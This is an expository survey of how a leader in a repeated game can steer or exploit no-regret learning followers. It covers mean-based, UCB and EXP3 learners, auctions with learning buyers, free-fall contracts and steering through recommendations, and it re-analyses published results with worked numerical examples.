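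Real mean-based followers are less predictable when totals are close. If γ is 0.01, the follower can choose freely among actions whose totals are within 10 of the highest, and play each of the others with a probability of up to 1 per cent. The leader can't rely on the follower's choices in the first 100 rounds, around round 550 or in the last 10 rounds. In the worst case, the leader would still earn about 0.6 per round. Deng and colleagues tie the game's payoffs to the learning rule by setting ε = √γ. With γ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, the leader's guaranteed earnings rise to about 0.97 per round.

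This need not leave the follower with any regret. In the table, it earns 50 in the build-up phase, loses 50 just after the switch and then earns nothing, for a total of 0. Playing only Mid or only Right would also have earned 0. *Mean-based algorithms* finds that in the general case, including the uncertain rounds, the follower's regret grows more slowly than T. The same paper shows that some versions of EXP3 are both mean-based and no-regret, although other mean-based rules can have regret proportional to T. A follower that monitors only its external regret would therefore not notice the manipulation. However, the follower in the table has a swap regret of 450, because it would have earned 1 more in each round it played Right if it had played Mid instead.

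The plan is riskier than a fixed mix. A follower that responds to each round's play would choose Left against Top and Mid against Bottom, which leaves the leader with −1 per round instead of the 0 it could have secured. The plan also depends on when the game ends. If the game goes on for another 100 rounds, the follower moves to Mid and the leader loses 200 of its 900. Going back to Top does not restart the plan, because Left is now 450 behind and gains only 0.1 per round. Left would need 4,500 rounds to catch up, and the leader would lose 2 in each of them while the follower stayed on Right.

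### Moving a point through regions

A mean-based follower's next choice depends almost entirely on the total payoff each action would have earned so far. Deng and colleagues therefore treat these totals as the coordinates of a point that starts at zero. Each of the follower's N actions has a region where that action's total is the highest, and the follower plays the action while the point is in that region. Each leader strategy moves the point in a particular direction.

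A plan is a sequence of strategies $x_1, x_2, \dots$, with $t_k$ as the share of the rounds that the leader spends on $x_k$. If $P_k$ is the position after stretch k, divided by the number of rounds T, then

$$P_k=P_{k-1}+t_k\big(U_F(x_k,1),\dots,U_F(x_k,N)\big),$$

where $U_F(x_k,i)$ is what action i earns the follower against $x_k$. The leader splits any stretch that crosses a border, so that each lies within the region of a single action $j_k$. Its average payoff is then

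$$U=\sum_k t_k\,U_L(x_k,j_k).$$

Let U* be the highest value that any plan can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can fix a plan in advance that earns arbitrarily close to U* per round against every mean-based follower. No plan fixed in advance can guarantee more against all of them.

Only differences between totals matter, so the three-action game can be tracked as a point with two coordinates, Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Top moves the point by (0.1, −1), and each round of Bottom moves it by (−1, 1). The plan takes the point from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then to (0, −450) and finally to (−450, 0).

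The leader earns 2 per round if it plays Bottom while both coordinates are negative, because the follower then plays Right. But Bottom also raises Mid's coordinate, so the point must first move far in the opposite direction. Only Top can move it there, and the leader loses 2 per round if it plays Top while the follower plays Right. Left's slight advantage under Top prevents this loss by keeping the follower on Left during the build-up, when the leader loses nothing.

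The map also shows why two actions are not enough. With two actions, the point moves along a line, and the follower changes its action only at zero, where the totals are tied. While the follower keeps playing an action, that action's total cannot fall behind the other's. The action is therefore a best response to the leader's average play over that stretch, and the leader can't earn more than the Stackelberg value from it. In the three-action game, the follower starts playing Right when Mid is 450 behind and continues until Mid catches up, so Right is not a best response to the leader's play during those rounds.

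If the leader changes strategy within a region, it can replace those strategies with their average without changing its payoff, so it only needs to change strategy at borders. Deng and colleagues conjecture that an optimal plan has at most N stretches, each in a different region. The path would either start at zero or form a cycle that returns the totals to the same proportions, at the same or a larger scale, so that the leader can repeat it. They left open whether the best plan is computable and, if so, how to compute it.

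In large games, even a leader that knows all payoffs and the follower's exact rule may be unable to compute a near-optimal plan efficiently. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose total payoff is within a certain constant times T of the best one. An earlier result of this kind covered multiplicative weights and leaders that choose a single move in each round. The new result covers a broad class of mean-based followers and holds even if the leader may randomize but is compared with the best plan that does not.

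The proof turns the independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked, into a planning problem for the leader. In the games it constructs, the leader has to activate a point before it can collect a reward from it, and additional follower actions limit the reward if the leader activates linked points. A leader that could plan nearly optimally could then distinguish networks with a large independent set from networks whose largest independent set is at most 1/128 of that size, which is NP-hard. The number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds, so the result does not rule out good plans for a game with three actions.

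### Which mixtures the leader can reach

Earning the most is a different goal from bringing the follower to a particular mixture of actions. The controllability study by Zhang and colleagues gives an exact test for a single follower, under the same assumptions as for several followers. The leader can move it between any two mixtures that use every action exactly when two conditions hold:

- The leader has a mixed strategy that uses all of its moves and makes the follower indifferent between all of its actions.
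- The leader's moves can change the differences between the follower's totals in every direction. In matrix terms, the follower's payoff matrix must have rank n − 1 after subtracting each column's average, where n is the number of follower actions.

If the first condition fails, some combination of the totals can only move in one direction. Together, the conditions imply that the leader needs at least as many moves as the follower has actions.

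Rock-Paper-Scissors meets both conditions. Zhang and colleagues change one entry, so that the follower gets 3 instead of 0 when both players choose Scissors. The leader's only strategy that makes the follower indifferent is now Rock with probability 2/3 and Scissors with probability 1/3. It never uses Paper, so the first condition fails. The leader can no longer raise Rock's total relative to the average of the other two, because playing Paper lowers it by 1.5 and playing Rock or Scissors leaves it unchanged.

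The leader in the three-action game also fails the test because it has only two moves. Top reduces the sum of the two coordinates by 0.9 per round and Bottom leaves it unchanged, so the point can never return to its starting position. The leader still earns nearly 1 per round, so a plan can be profitable without full control. The test also doesn't measure what the leader gives up while steering.

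### Selling to a learning buyer

In some economic settings, the leader sets the terms and its best plan is simple. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* considers a seller that offers one item per round, such as an advertising slot. In each round, the buyer's value for the item is 1/4 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, or 1 with probability 1/4. The buyer learns how to bid and keeps a separate record for each value.

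A seller that knows these probabilities but charges a fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose it instead lets the buyer bid 0 or 1, where a bid of 0 wins nothing and a bid of 1 always wins the item. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that.

| Buyer's value | Gain per purchase while the item is free | Loss per purchase at a price of 1 | When the record for bidding 1 falls to zero |
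|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | Round 800 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Round 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

From round 601 to 800, the buyer pays 1 in every round, although the item is worth that much to it in only a quarter of them. After round 800, it stops buying when its value is 1/4, so it buys in half of the remaining 400 rounds. The seller earns 200 in each of these periods, or 400 in total.

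The seller can earn almost the full average value of the item, 1/2 per round or 600 in total, by offering more bid levels and staggering their free and expensive periods. The buyer then gets the item in nearly every round but gains almost nothing. The seller fixes the terms in advance, and the same terms work for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. That case is harder because the seller can earn the full value only if the item goes to the buyer who values it most, so the seller can't give it to just any buyer in the early rounds.

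These schemes require a buyer that will bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never does that, the seller can still profit from a falling minimum price. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400 and costs 1/4. When its value is 1/2, the buyer switches to the lower bid as soon as it starts to win. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because the lower bid's total payoff catches up only in round 1,200. The seller earns 350, compared with 300 from a fixed price.

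The difference is much larger for some distributions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* gives a family of such distributions in which the highest value is H times the lowest. The best fixed price earns 1 per round, a falling minimum price earns on the order of ln ln H, and the item's average value is on the order of ln H.

A reasonable buyer might keep paying more than the item is worth because the buyer doesn't know whether high prices will last. Search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices, so an advertiser has to rely on experience. The paper also cites evidence that bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning, but that evidence does not establish that the bidders are mean-based, which the seller's plan requires.

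### Contracts that pay first and then stop

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) describe the best auctions against mean-based buyers as fairly impractical, because they alternate between ordinary auctions and huge charges. They find a simpler plan for a leader that hires a follower. The leader sees whether a project succeeds but not how hard the follower worked, so it can only pay for success. Pay is the leader's move in this game, unlike the payments discussed earlier, which the leader adds to an existing game. Each success is worth 1 to the leader.

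| Follower's effort | Cost to the follower | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

If the leader pays a share α of each success, the follower earns α/2 − 1/6 from medium effort and α − 1/2 from high effort. Medium effort becomes worthwhile at α = 1/3, and high effort becomes the better choice at α = 2/3. The leader earns 1/3 per round at either share, the most possible under any fixed contract.

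Now suppose the leader offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of 1,200 rounds and then pays nothing. The follower's totals, ignoring the small extra amount, are as follows:

| After round | Total for no effort | Total for medium effort | Total for high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

The follower works hard for 600 rounds and earns the leader 200. When the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per round and medium effort only 1/6, so the follower moves to medium effort. Gains from the earlier rounds keep medium effort ahead of doing nothing until the last round, and the leader collects another 300 without paying. The leader's total is 500, compared with 400 under the best fixed contract. The follower ends with nothing, although a fixed share of 2/3 would have earned it 200.

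Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because the follower drops through its actions once the pay stops. They prove that no other plan does better against mean-based followers when projects either succeed or fail, and that a leader can calculate the best share and stopping time efficiently. The problem is tractable because the follower's choice depends only on the average share offered so far. As that average changes, the follower moves through the levels of effort without skipping any. The proof uses this to rearrange any plan, without loss to the leader, first into one where effort only declines and eventually into a free-fall contract.

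With more than two possible outcomes, the result still holds if the leader chooses one pay schedule and then only scales it up or down. If the leader can change how pay depends on the outcome, it can sometimes do better.

In some contract problems, the leader and the follower both earn more than under the best fixed contract, by a factor with no upper limit. Guruganesh and colleagues contrast this with auctions, where the seller can take a mean-based buyer's entire gain.

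The leader needs to know when the relationship will end. If the plan above ends after 600 rounds, the leader has earned 200, the same as under a fixed contract. If it continues to round 2,400, the follower stops working after round 1,200 and the leader ends with only 500, compared with 800 under a fixed contract. Restarting the free fall would mean paying a follower for whom high effort already has a poor record.

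Suppose the leader wants to beat the best fixed contract by some percentage, however small. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no plan can guarantee that margin for every date in the range. If the latest possible end date is a known multiple of the earliest, the leader can still gain some advantage, but it shrinks as that multiple grows.

### Smaller gains in zero-sum games

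When one player's gain is the other's loss, the game has a value v, the average payoff the leader can guarantee against any opponent. Over T rounds, a follower with regret R holds the leader to a total of at most vT + R, so the leader's average gain above v shrinks toward zero as T grows. In the three-action game, by contrast, the leader gains 0.9 per round however long the game lasts, if the leader knows the length in advance.

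*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how much of this limited gain a leader can collect from follow-the-regularized-leader followers with a constant learning rate η. If the leader plays the fixed strategy that guarantees v, it profits while the follower is still learning which of its actions are bad. The total profit is on the order of 1/η for each bad action. For a multiplicative-weights follower that starts by playing one good and one bad action with equal probability, the total is about 0.69/η, or 69 when η = 0.01. This holds however much worse the bad action is, as long as the follower has time to abandon it.

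This gains the leader nothing in Rock-Paper-Scissors, because all three actions are equally good against a leader that plays each move with equal probability. But the leader can still profit from the follower's delayed reaction by alternating between strategies. Suppose the two play a game of matching coins, where the follower wins 1 if the coins match and the leader wins 1 if they differ, so v is 1/2. The leader shows heads, which makes a multiplicative-weights follower slightly more likely to choose heads, and then shows tails. The leader wins that second round with probability about 1/2 + η/4, and the follower's totals are then level again. Repeating these two rounds gains the leader about ηT/8 over T rounds, or 12.5 with η = 0.01 and T = 10,000. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that the leader can achieve a gain proportional to ηT in most randomly generated zero-sum games, though the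 guaranteed amount shrinks as the number of actions grows.

A slower learner therefore loses more while it discovers which of its actions are bad, but less to alternation. Raising η to 0.1 cuts the first loss from 69 to about 7 and increases the second from 12.5 to about 125. A follower can keep both losses on the order of √T by choosing a learning rate proportional to 1/√T.

Planning is also much easier in these games. The complexity paper by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis shows that the leader can play a best response to the follower's current probabilities in each round, without randomizing or looking ahead. Each move earns at least v. No plan can earn more than vT + R in total, where R is the follower's regret, so this one falls short of the best by at most R.

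## A UCB follower: reward the target, then switch

A UCB follower never explores at random, so a leader that knows the follower's record can calculate how long it will keep choosing an action that has turned bad. Kocabay and colleagues use this to apply the build-up and switch plan to UCB followers, and conclude that the leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value. Their formula for when the follower abandons the action is correct, but in their main experiment the leader earned less than the Stackelberg value, and a simpler plan would have earned more.

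### What the plan requires

The follower uses the index of UCB1 with an adjustable exploration bonus,

$$\hat\mu_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_j}},$$

where c sets how strongly it explores. UCB1 uses c = √2, or about 1.41. The leader knows c, both players' payoffs, and the follower's counts and averages.

The leader also needs two strategies. Under the first, the target gives the follower an average reward of α, more than any other action does. Under the second, the target gives only ρ and some other action gives more, but the leader earns L* for as long as the follower stays on the target. L* must exceed the Stackelberg value V.

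During the build-up phase, the leader plays the first strategy until the target b has the highest index:

$$\hat\mu_b+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln s}{N_b}}>\max_{j\ne b}\left[\hat\mu_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln s}{N_j}}\right],$$

where s is the first round after the switch. If rewards are noisy, the leader subtracts an allowance for error from the target's average and adds one to each of the others. A leader that sees only the follower's actions knows the counts but has to estimate the averages, which lengthens the build-up further.

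After the switch, the averages and counts of the other actions stay frozen while the follower plays the target. Suppose the build-up took τ rounds, in which the follower played the target N times for a total reward of M. After q more rounds on the target, it plays the target again if

$$\frac{M+q\rho}{N+q}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\tau+q+1)}{N+q}}>\max_{j\ne b}\left[\hat\mu_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\tau+q+1)}{N_j}}\right].$$

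The first q at which this fails is the length of the lock-in, Δ.

Once the follower leaves, the leader goes back to its Stackelberg strategy. If it earns at least H per round during the build-up and V per round after the follower leaves, its total exceeds V times the number of rounds T when

$$\Delta\,(L^*-V)>\tau\,(V-H).$$

The left side is the gain from the lock-in, and the right side is the most the leader can lose during the build-up. The condition relies on the leader earning V afterwards, but the Stackelberg strategy can leave the follower indifferent between the target and another action.

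### Why the follower leaves in round 4,528

Kocabay and colleagues test the plan in a small game, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays Target | Follower plays Other |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Generous | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays Selfish | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The follower's c is 0.2, and its rewards have no noise. The leader plays Generous until the follower has about 1,000 good results from Target, and then switches to Selfish. The reported rounds fit a follower that has by then played Target 1,001 times for a reward of 1 and Other once for a reward of 0. Putting these numbers into the lock-in formula gives:

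| Round | Average for Target | Index of Target | Index of Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,003 | 1.000 | 1.017 | 0.526 |
| 2,003 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.551 |
| 3,003 | 0.633 | 0.644 | 0.566 |
| 4,003 | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.576 |
| 4,527 | 0.572 | 0.58029 | 0.58027 |
| 4,528 | 0.572 | 0.58027 | 0.58028 |

The follower leaves Target in round 4,528, as in the experiment, after a lock-in of 3,525 rounds. Other's average is still 0 then, so its index consists entirely of the exploration bonus. When the follower plays Other again, it receives 0.55, which raises Other's index to about 0.69. If the leader keeps playing Selfish, the follower stays on Other for more than 300 rounds before it plays Target again.

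UCB also reacts slowly when nobody is steering it. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated UCB1 with three actions over 10,000 rounds. One action's chance of success rose from 0.4 to 0.9 in round 3,000 and fell back in round 5,000. UCB1 detected the rise quickly because it had seldom tried that action, which therefore had a large bonus. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the best action.

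### The published results

The table gives all the results that Kocabay and colleagues report. The baseline is a leader that plays its Stackelberg strategy throughout.

| Game and follower | Leader's total | Baseline total | Difference | Share of rounds on target | Switch | Follower leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrix games, UCB | 2,107.27 | 9,896.70 | −7,789.43 | 0.6% | 34 | 36 |
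| Security game, UCB | 3,058.05 | 3,048.45 | +9.60 | 0.4% | 34 | 36 |
| Toy game, UCB, leader stays on Selfish | 4,950.00 | 95,008.68 | −90,058.68 | 3.0% | 1,002 | 4,528 |
| Toy game, UCB, leader returns to baseline | 150,187.61 | 95,008.68 | +55,178.93 | 82.9% | 1,002 | 4,528 |
| Toy game, UCB with change-point detector, leader returns to baseline | 94,481.64 | 95,008.68 | −527.04 | 52.5% | 1,002 | 1,005 |
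| Toy game, EXP3-style follower, leader returns to baseline | 172,435.94 | 89,671.03 | +82,764.91 | 95.3% | 1,056.2 | 1,070.2 |

In the matrix games, the leader earned about a fifth of what the baseline did. The follower's c was 2 there, so in round 36 an action it had tried ten times still had a bonus of about 1.2, more than the range of rewards. A 34-round build-up cannot hold such a follower for long, and it left the target in the second round after the switch. In the security game, the lock-in was equally short and the gain was 0.3 per cent.

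The leader may also have little to gain in random games. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) measured how much more than the Stackelberg value a leader can earn with the best possible sequence of moves. Their follower always plays the action with the best past record, without an exploration bonus. Over 500 random games per setting, the average gain was consistently low when the two players' payoffs were independent, and much larger in zero-sum games. They suggest that games with independent payoffs often contain outcomes that suit both players, so the leader gains less from deception.

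In the toy game, the leader loses heavily if it stays on Selfish. The follower returns to Target only about 1,425 times in the last 195,000 rounds, and the leader earns nothing in the other rounds.

The change-point detector resets the follower's record when rewards drop sharply. With it, the follower left Target in the third round after the switch, and the leader did slightly worse than the baseline. This is an easy case for a detector, because Target's reward falls from 1 to 0.45 and the follower sees the lower reward every time it plays Target. A follower can't see an improvement in an action it has stopped playing, so *DAL* (2025), a framework for bandits whose rewards change abruptly, combines change detectors with forced exploration. A leader could make the drop smaller by rewarding Target less before the switch, but Target would then have a weaker record when the switch comes.

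The EXP3 row shows averages over five runs, which varied a lot. The follower chooses at random, so "leaves" means only that it happened to draw Other, which it did on average 14 rounds after the switch. Nearly all of the leader's income therefore came after the leader had returned to the baseline strategy, while the follower still favoured Target.

### Did the leader beat the Stackelberg value?

Kocabay and colleagues compare the leader's earnings with those of the baseline leader, not with the Stackelberg value. The figures below are calculated from their payoffs and totals and do not appear in their paper.

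If the leader plays Generous with probability g, the follower's expected reward is g + 0.45(1 − g) from Target and 0.55(1 − g) from Other. These are equal at g = 1/11. The leader then plays Selfish with probability 10/11 and earns an average of 10/11 per round if the follower chooses Target. The Stackelberg value is therefore 10/11 per round, or about 181,800 over the experiment's 200,000 rounds. The leader that switched earned 150,188 against UCB and 172,436 against EXP3, both below the Stackelberg total.

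It beat the baseline because the baseline did badly. The baseline's total of 95,008.68 is exactly what a leader earns if it plays Selfish with probability 0.909 and the follower chooses Target 104,520 times. At that probability, Target is better for the follower by only 0.0001, so a UCB follower chooses the two actions almost equally often. The Stackelberg value is calculated as if the follower always chose Target.

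The profit condition also fails. The leader loses 1,002 × 10/11, or about 911, during the build-up and gains only 3,525 × 1/11, or about 320, during the lock-in, for a net loss of about 590 by the time the follower leaves. The other 31,040 of the shortfall arises later, because the leader returns to a strategy that makes the follower almost indifferent.

Only 3,525 of the leader's total of 150,188 comes from the lock-in. The rest comes from the baseline strategy, which does better after the build-up because Target's average still includes the 1,001 rewards of 1. Those rewards mostly serve to break a tie, and they keep the follower on Target in 83 per cent of the remaining rounds, compared with 52 per cent when the leader uses the baseline alone.

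A leader can break the tie more cheaply by playing Generous slightly more often, as in the safe plan with a margin. For the same UCB follower over 200,000 rounds, steady play gives approximately:

| Margin for Target | Probability of Generous | Rounds on Other | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.091 | 95,500 | 95,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.092 | 59,500 | 127,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 3,600 | 176,700 |
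| 0.015 | 0.105 | 1,800 | 177,500 |
| 0.05 | 0.136 | 200 | 172,600 |

With a margin between 0.01 and 0.02, the leader earns about 177,000. That is about 27,000 more than with the build-up and switch plan, and the leader doesn't need to know the follower's record.

### How the lock-in grows with the build-up

To beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round, the leader needs a lock-in that covers a constant share of the game. Kocabay and colleagues combine a lock-in proportional to T with a build-up of at most order √(T ln T), which makes the leader's loss from the build-up negligible. But one of their lemmas shows why a build-up of that size does not imply a lock-in proportional to T.

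Suppose the other actions' indices never exceed a constant Γ that lies between ρ and α. Even without its bonus, the target stays ahead for

$$\frac{M-\Gamma N}{\Gamma-\rho}=N\,\frac{\alpha-\Gamma}{\Gamma-\rho}$$

rounds if its average at the switch is α. If the best rival index stays close to Γ, the follower leaves soon afterwards, since the target's own bonus is small by then. The lock-in therefore grows in proportion to the build-up. In the toy game Γ is about 0.58, and the formula gives 3.2 rounds of lock-in for each round of build-up. The exact ratio, which includes the target's bonus, is 3.5. The profit condition requires more than 10.

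For 200,000 rounds, √(T ln T) is about 1,560, so at a ratio of 3.2 the lock-in would last about 5,000 rounds, or 2.5 per cent of the game. For 20 million rounds, the share would fall to 0.3 per cent. A short build-up can produce a lock-in proportional to T only if Γ moves closer to ρ as T grows, or if the other actions' indices stay below ρ. In the second case, the follower would stay on the target without any build-up.

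The profit theorem therefore assumes a long lock-in rather than proving one. The bound on the leader's loss during the build-up is also partly assumed, since it takes the build-up to last at most a multiple of √(T ln T) rounds and counts a loss of at most 1 per round. Kocabay and colleagues do establish an exact rule for how long a UCB follower stays with the target after the switch and a sufficient condition for the leader to profit, both of which the leader can check before it starts.

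The toy game can satisfy the profit condition if the build-up is much shorter. Suppose the leader plays Generous only for the follower's first trial of each action and then switches. The follower leaves in round 311. Over the first 310 rounds, the leader earns 308, about 26 more than the Stackelberg value of about 282. Each of the next few rounds of build-up would add about eight rounds of lock-in, which gain 8/11 in total relative to the Stackelberg value, but the build-up round itself would lose 10/11.

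This short lock-in depends on the follower's single bad result from Other. The leader loses nothing by causing that result, because it earns 0 whenever the follower plays Other. A leader that can predict the follower's choices can do this repeatedly. It plays Generous when the follower is about to try Other and Selfish the rest of the time, so the follower always gets 0 from Other. The follower tries Other at the start, around round 300 and around round 30,000. The leader earns 1 in all the remaining rounds, for a total of 199,997 out of 200,000, without any build-up.

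Here the leader uses legal moves in the game to exploit the weakness of deterministic rules that Belmega and colleagues describe. The follower's regret is about 20,000, or 0.1 per round, so the follower is not no-regret in this game. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't beat the Stackelberg value against a no-regret follower with two actions, but their proof therefore doesn't cover this follower. If the leader has all the knowledge the plan assumes, UCB followers are even more exploitable than the published experiments suggest.

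### Misjudging the follower's exploration

That knowledge includes c, which has a large effect on the lock-in. The table applies the lock-in formula to the toy game with about 1,000 rounds of build-up and different values of c:

| c | Lock-in, in rounds | Profit condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Until the game ends | Holds |
| 0.15 | About 22,800 | Holds |
| 0.20 | 3,525 | Fails |
| 0.30 | 598 | Fails |
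| 0.71 | About 240 | Fails |
| 1.41 (UCB1) | About 70 | Fails |

At c = 0.1, Other's bonus after one trial never reaches 0.45 within 200,000 rounds, so the follower stays on Target to the end. The leader earns about 199,000 and clearly beats the Stackelberg value. At c = 1.41, the follower returns to Other about twelve times during the build-up, so the two indices are already close at the switch.

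Kocabay and colleagues also calculate how far the leader can misjudge c. If its estimate is off by at most κ, the follower still chooses the target in round s as long as the target's calculated lead exceeds

$$\kappa\sqrt{\ln s}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_b}}+\max_{j\ne b}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_j}}\right).$$

In the toy game, Target leads by 0.49 in the first round after the switch, which allows for an error of up to 0.18 in c for that round only. If the leader plans for c = 0.2 and the true value is 0.3, the follower still chooses Target right after the switch, but stops after 598 rounds instead of 3,525. The leader then earns 54 more than the Stackelberg value during the lock-in, but still loses 911 during the build-up.

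Whether a real follower would use a c as low as 0.2 depends largely on how noisy its rewards are. For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines prove bounds that require c to be above about 0.71 for a version of UCB that ignores old rewards, and above about 1.41 for a version that gives old rewards less weight. They also prove that a rule like UCB, which seldom tries inferior actions, can take a long time to detect that one of them has become the best. In simulations in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (2020), UCB's regret grew in proportion to T when rewards varied widely and its exploration scale was a tenth of the correct one, but the same reduction improved its performance when rewards varied little. A low c therefore suits a game without noise, such as the toy game, but is risky for a follower whose rewards fluctuate.

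Noise would also make the toy game's lock-in hard to guarantee, because the lock-in depends on a single trial of Other, and one observation needs the widest allowance for error. But noise does not always protect learners. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study zero-sum games in which follow-the-regularized-leader followers see only noisy versions of their total payoffs. If the follower's average response is exploitable, a leader that knows the learning rule and can estimate that response can still gain on the order of √T above the game's value, the same rate as without noise, even though it never sees the noise. Their proof does not cover UCB followers.

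## Recommendations and control of information

A leader that knows something its followers don't can steer them by choosing what to tell them. The followers do not have to trust the leader, because they can learn from their own rewards whether its advice is worth following.

### Advice that a follower can test

Suppose again that B yields 0.9 on good days and 0.1 on bad days, that half of all days are good, and that A always yields 0.6. Only the leader can tell which days are good. The follower can treat each recommendation as a context, which means that it keeps one record for rounds in which the leader recommends A and another for rounds in which it recommends B. It doesn't need to know how common good days are or how the leader decides what to recommend. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, measure how well such a follower does by its contextual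 regret,

$$\max_d\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(v(\theta_t,d(s_t))-v(\theta_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the recommendation, $\theta_t$ is what only the leader knows, $a_t$ is the follower's action and v is its reward. The maximum is over all rules d that assign one action to each recommendation. A follower that runs a separate bandit algorithm for each recommendation can keep this regret on the order of √(KST), with K actions and S possible recommendations.

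If the leader recommends B only on good days, the follower plays B half of the time and earns 0.75 per round. The leader can get more rounds of B by also recommending it on a share q of the bad days. B's average in the rounds when the leader recommends it is then

$$\frac{0.9+0.1\,q}{1+q},$$

which is at least 0.6 as long as q is at most 0.6. The leader can therefore have the follower on B in up to 80 per cent of rounds without paying anything. At that point the follower earns 0.6 per round, the same as if it ignored the leader. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In their standard model, the follower knows the leader's rule and calculates what each recommendation implies, whereas a learning follower finds out by experience.

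### Targets that payments alone cannot reach

Payments that shrink to zero on average can bring followers to an equilibrium in which each plays one fixed action. Zhang and colleagues show that this result does not extend to equilibria in which followers randomise. In their example, two followers each choose A or B and earn 1 if their choices match and −1 if they differ. The leader wants them to differ as often as possible, perhaps because a third player loses 10 whenever they match. In the leader's best equilibrium, both choose at random, so they differ half of the time.

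Suppose that in each round the followers play an equilibrium of the game with payments included, choosing one without randomness whenever it exists. They then have no regret. If they settle on different actions, the leader must be offering each of them at least 2, because a follower offered less would gain by switching to match the other. If every equilibrium involves randomness, each outcome in which their choices differ must cost the leader more than 2. The followers therefore either match or cost the leader at least 2, so getting them to differ in half of the rounds costs at least 1 per round on average.

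If the leader can give advice, it can do the randomising itself. It tosses a separate coin for each follower and privately recommends A or B. A follower learns nothing about the other's recommendation from its own, so obeying is as good as disobeying, and a small bonus for obeying makes obedience the better choice. Obeying is a fixed strategy, so the payment rule for fixed targets applies, and the average payment can again go to zero.

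Zhang and colleagues prove that the same method, using advice as well as vanishing payments, can steer no-regret followers to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is a rule for sending recommendations, possibly based on information that only the leader has, under which no follower gains by disobeying if the others obey. These equilibria include all Nash equilibria in which players randomize and many outcomes in which the followers' actions depend on one another. The rates are the same as for fixed targets, but the constants are larger because recommendations add branches to the game. To limit this growth, the leader stops advising once two followers have disobeyed in a round, which keeps the number of possible endings to at most the cube of the original number.

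In the example with good and bad days, recommending B in 80 per cent of rounds leaves the follower indifferent about obeying. A bonus of 0.05 for obeying makes it strictly better to do so. With a regret of 2,000 over a million rounds, the follower ignores a recommendation of B at most 40,000 times, so it plays B in at least 76 per cent of rounds, and the leader pays at most 0.04 per round. Without advice, the leader would have to pay at least 0.074 per round to get B played as often. As the game gets longer, the leader can shrink the bonus toward zero, but it can't do the same with the payments it would need without advice.

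A leader that knows the payoffs but has not worked out the best equilibrium can search for it while steering. It chooses recommendations using its own no-regret rule, which penalizes recommendations that followers would gain by disobeying. If the leader sees the followers' complete strategies, the average payment, the directness gap and the leader's own shortfall all shrink like $T^{-1/6}$. Cutting their bounds to a tenth takes a million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many when the target is known.

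### The investment game

Yorulmaz and colleagues study what happens when the target is not an equilibrium of any kind. Two followers decide in each round whether to invest, and the leader wants both to do so. The state is good with probability ψ and bad otherwise, and only the leader observes it. A follower that doesn't invest earns nothing. One that does earns:

| | Other follower invests | Other follower doesn't |
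|---|---|---|
| Good state | $z+y_G$ | z |
| Bad state | $z+y_B$ | z |

Here $z$ and $y_G$ are positive and $y_B$ is negative. The leader fixes the probability of sending each of two public signals in each state, and both followers see the signal before they choose.

If $z+y_B$ is positive, investing is always the better choice and the followers need no steering. Otherwise, information alone may not be enough to steer them. Suppose ψ is 0.7, z is 0.2, $y_G$ is 0.1 and $y_B$ is −1.2. When both invest, each earns 0.3 in the good state and loses 1.0 in the bad state, for an average loss of 0.09 per round. This average stays the same however the leader divides the rounds among its signals, so after at least one signal, a follower must be better off not investing. Yorulmaz and colleagues use this argument to prove that no signalling policy reaches every target. They also prove that some targets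 require a constant payment per round, even with signals.

In this example, if the leader sends the same signal in every good round and in 70 per cent of bad rounds, investing breaks even on that signal, and both followers can be willing to invest without payment in 91 per cent of rounds. In the other 9 per cent, they know that the state is bad, and the leader would have to pay each of them 1.0 to invest. That averages 0.09 per follower per round, the same as it would cost to pay both in every round and tell them nothing. Signals therefore save the leader money only if it accepts that the followers will not both invest in every round.

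Yorulmaz and colleagues set a higher payment, one that makes investing the better choice in each state separately. In the example, this takes more than 1.0 per round. A follower that can't see the state responds to its average payoff, so just over 0.09 is enough when the signals reveal nothing.

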